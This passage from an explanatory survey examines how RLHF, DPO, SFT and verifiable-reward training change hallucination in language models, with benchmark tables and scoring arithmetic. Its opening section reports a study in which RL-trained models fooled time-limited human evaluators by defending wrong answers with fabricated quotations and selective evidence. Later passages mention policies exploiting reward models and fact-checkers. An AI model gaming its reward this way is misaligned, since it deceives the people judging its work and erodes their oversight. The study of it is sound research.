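In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Training started from a supervised model and used PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The second task was programming, where the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The pilot study had shown that people also judge programs with a couple of easy tests.

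Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to do the same for each program. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval of wrong outputs |
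|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models were right barely more often than before, but people approved of their outputs more. After the model was trained on the first reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results aren't due to a change in which questions were hard.

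In the question task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. A fabricated quotation from the passage is the kind of error that the OpenAI group wanted its reward to penalise heavily, but here training rewarded it because it made the answer more convincing.

Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of that length, not three minutes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people cannot check everything, and it probably overstates the problem for short texts. Giving labellers more time may not be enough, though. The first reward was based on judgements made without a time limit, yet it led to the largest rise in mistaken approval. The policy may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model that the labellers did not share, which is the over-optimisation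 that Stiennon and colleagues saw in summaries.

### Comparisons between training stages

Other comparisons from the same period had mixed results. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) applied RLHF to two supervised models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna, and found fewer invented facts. The reduction was clear in biomedicine and on general questions but slight in science. The answers also became more concise. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average over SFT and preference training combined, whether the last stage used PPO or DPO. SFT caused most of that fall, so the result is not mainly evidence against preference training.

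A more recent comparison covers one model's whole training. The developers of OLMo 3 published its 7-billion-parameter version after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Becker and colleagues tested each version on WildHalu and the 500 biographies, as they had tested their own models. The table gives the number of wrong claims to the nearest hundred, calculated from the share and number of supported claims. The last two rows show models that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model, using only SFT on demonstrations by volunteers.

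| Version of OLMo 3, 7B | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Wrong claims | Share supported | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Wrong claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 6,939 | 2,000 | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 25 | 7,566 | 2,300 | 76.6% | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 29 | 7,235 | 2,000 | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% |
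| SFT, volunteers' answers | 6 | 7,830 | 2,200 | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 9,000 | 37.3% |
| SFT, answers rewritten to fit the model | 40 | 6,730 | 1,400 | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 | 47.3% |

In biographies, the final version made less than half as many wrong claims as the SFT version and slightly more correct ones. But it also declined to write 229 of the 500 biographies, which could account for nearly all of the fall in errors. The SFT version made about 31 claims per biography, so writing 220 fewer biographies than it did would remove about 6,800 claims. If 88% of those were wrong, which is plausible for people the model knows little about, the refusals alone would explain the drop of about 5,900 wrong claims.

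The later versions made about 18 correct claims per biography they wrote, compared with 9 for the SFT version. Some of that increase comes from refusing to write about the hardest people. But the total number of correct claims also rose, which refusals cannot explain, since a model that writes about fewer people should make fewer correct claims. The later versions must therefore have written more true claims about the people they did cover. They still made about 17 wrong claims per biography at the end.

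On WildHalu, where the models rarely refused, the share of supported claims hardly changed. DPO added about 630 correct claims and 340 wrong ones, which is a net gain only for readers to whom a wrong claim does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct claim does good.

The objective cannot be credited with all of these changes, because each stage also used different data. Most of the refusals appeared with DPO, but training pairs in which "I don't know" is preferred to a made-up biography could teach a model to refuse under almost any objective. The models trained only with SFT support this. Rewriting the demonstrations to leave out facts the base model had not learned raised refusals from 3 to 120 and gave a higher supported share on WildHalu than any of the three official versions. Even the choice of ordinary demonstrations made a difference of nearly seven points in biographies.

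It is also unclear how much the final stages of a commercial recipe improve on this. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 85.9% on WildHalu and 60.5% on biographies, after declining to write 243 of them. It scored higher than every model Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model, and it made more correct claims. But Alibaba has not released the data mixture or the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell which stage was responsible. A larger set of demonstrations does not seem to be enough by itself. SFT on the much larger Tülu 3 collection produced a score of 34.4% on biographies, slightly below the 36.0% from SFT on the volunteers' answers.

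### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues suggest why later training might leave many invented facts in place. Their bound implies that even a well-trained base model will make errors on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know them. But most tests and many rewards give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best on average by always guessing.

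Take a guess with a 30% chance of being right. If an error costs c points, its expected score is

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × c

while "I don't know" scores 0.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | guess |
| 1/3 | 0.07 | guess |
| 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

A small penalty for wrong answers is not enough to discourage low-confidence guesses. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and abstaining scores 0, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c. This is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose sets c to t/(1 − t), which makes the threshold exactly t.

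A test that doesn't penalize errors can score a model that guesses well above one that abstains. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first guesses on those 40 and the second abstains. With no penalty, the first is expected to score 72 and the second 60, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the first, even though it is expected to give 28 false answers and the second none. If the test deducts a point for each error, the first model's expected score drops to 44 and the second's stays at 60.

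The same arithmetic applies when the score is a reward in reinforcement learning. Guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training makes abstaining less and less likely. Human preferences can have a similar, unintended effect. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked down refusals more than any other fault and missed most false statements, which amounts to a low c and a negative score for "I don't know".

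### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering often learn from rewards of this kind, since a program can easily check a final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared several of them with ordinary models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Qwen's QwQ with an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 of the same size. It also included smaller models trained by SFT on solutions written by R1. On three benchmarks of false statements, including TruthfulQA, the models had much higher error rates after reasoning training.

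*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found more mixed results on two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning answered more questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained with reinforcement learning straight from a base model did worse, and so did small models trained only on a stronger model's solutions. Both studies agree about these small models, which were trained on demonstrations from a model with more knowledge than they had.

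The two studies disagree about the full sequence of stages, but they measured different things. Accuracy counts correct answers, so a model that guesses more can gain accuracy while inventing more facts, as in the example with 100 questions. In one of the first study's benchmarks, models judged which of two answers was correct. This tests whether models recognise errors and is only weak evidence of how often they would produce them. A comparison that reported correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would be more conclusive than either study.

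### Rewards for checked facts and for abstention

If raters miss errors, a developer can use software to look for them. Goldberg suggested in 2023 that language models had become good enough to supply the reward. A model trained with ordinary supervision would check whether a new answer means the same as a person's answer, or whether one contains facts the other lacks. It could also generate questions from one text and check whether the other answers them.

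Such a reward would score "The fire killed three people" the same as the reference "The blaze killed three people", and it would mark "seven" as wrong. The likelihood loss fails to make this distinction, and the reward makes it without a human rating each new answer. But because answers are checked against the reference, an unsupported detail in the reference would count as correct, and a true detail missing from it could count as an error. The policy may also learn to exploit whatever the checking model fails to detect, as it does with a reward model trained on human preferences.

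Goldberg also described a reward that gives a high score for a correct answer, a medium-to-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for an error. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces, so a model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it. Goldberg's solution is to start with some supervised training on such answers, although the model may then use them too often.

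*TruthRL* (2025) tested this idea by comparing a binary reward with one that treats abstaining differently from a wrong answer. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the binary reward gave the highest accuracy of any method tested, but the model also gave many false answers and lost the ability to abstain, as the expected scores predict. Trained with the other reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that could consult retrieved documents had a hallucination rate 24.1% lower than the same model with prompting alone, and answered more questions correctly.

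Ordinary SFT on the same task raised both accuracy and the rate of false answers. SFT methods that teach the model when to express uncertainty reduced false answers with little or no loss of accuracy, which agrees with what Becker and colleagues found when they rewrote demonstrations. These methods still balanced accuracy and false answers less well than the reward for abstention did. On this evidence, how training treats "I don't know" matters at least as much as whether it uses demonstrations or rewards.

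Short answers are easy to score because each is right, wrong or an abstention. A biography contains dozens of claims, and rewarding the share that are supported encourages the model to say very little, because nine correct claims out of ten score 90% while a single correct claim scores 100%. A reward of 1 for each correct claim and −c for each wrong one avoids this, since including a claim then raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being true is above c/(1 + c). F-DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, adds a comparable penalty for factual errors, but only once per pair.

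The choice of c changes which training looks best. With c = 1, the five versions of OLMo 3 score, in thousands, 5.0 on WildHalu after SFT, 5.3 after DPO, 5.3 after verifiable rewards, 5.6 after SFT on the volunteers' answers and 5.3 after SFT on the rewritten answers. With c = 3, the version trained on the rewritten answers scores highest at 2.5, and no other version scores above 1.3. Becker and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the demonstrations and then training with a reward for factual accuracy would do better than either alone.
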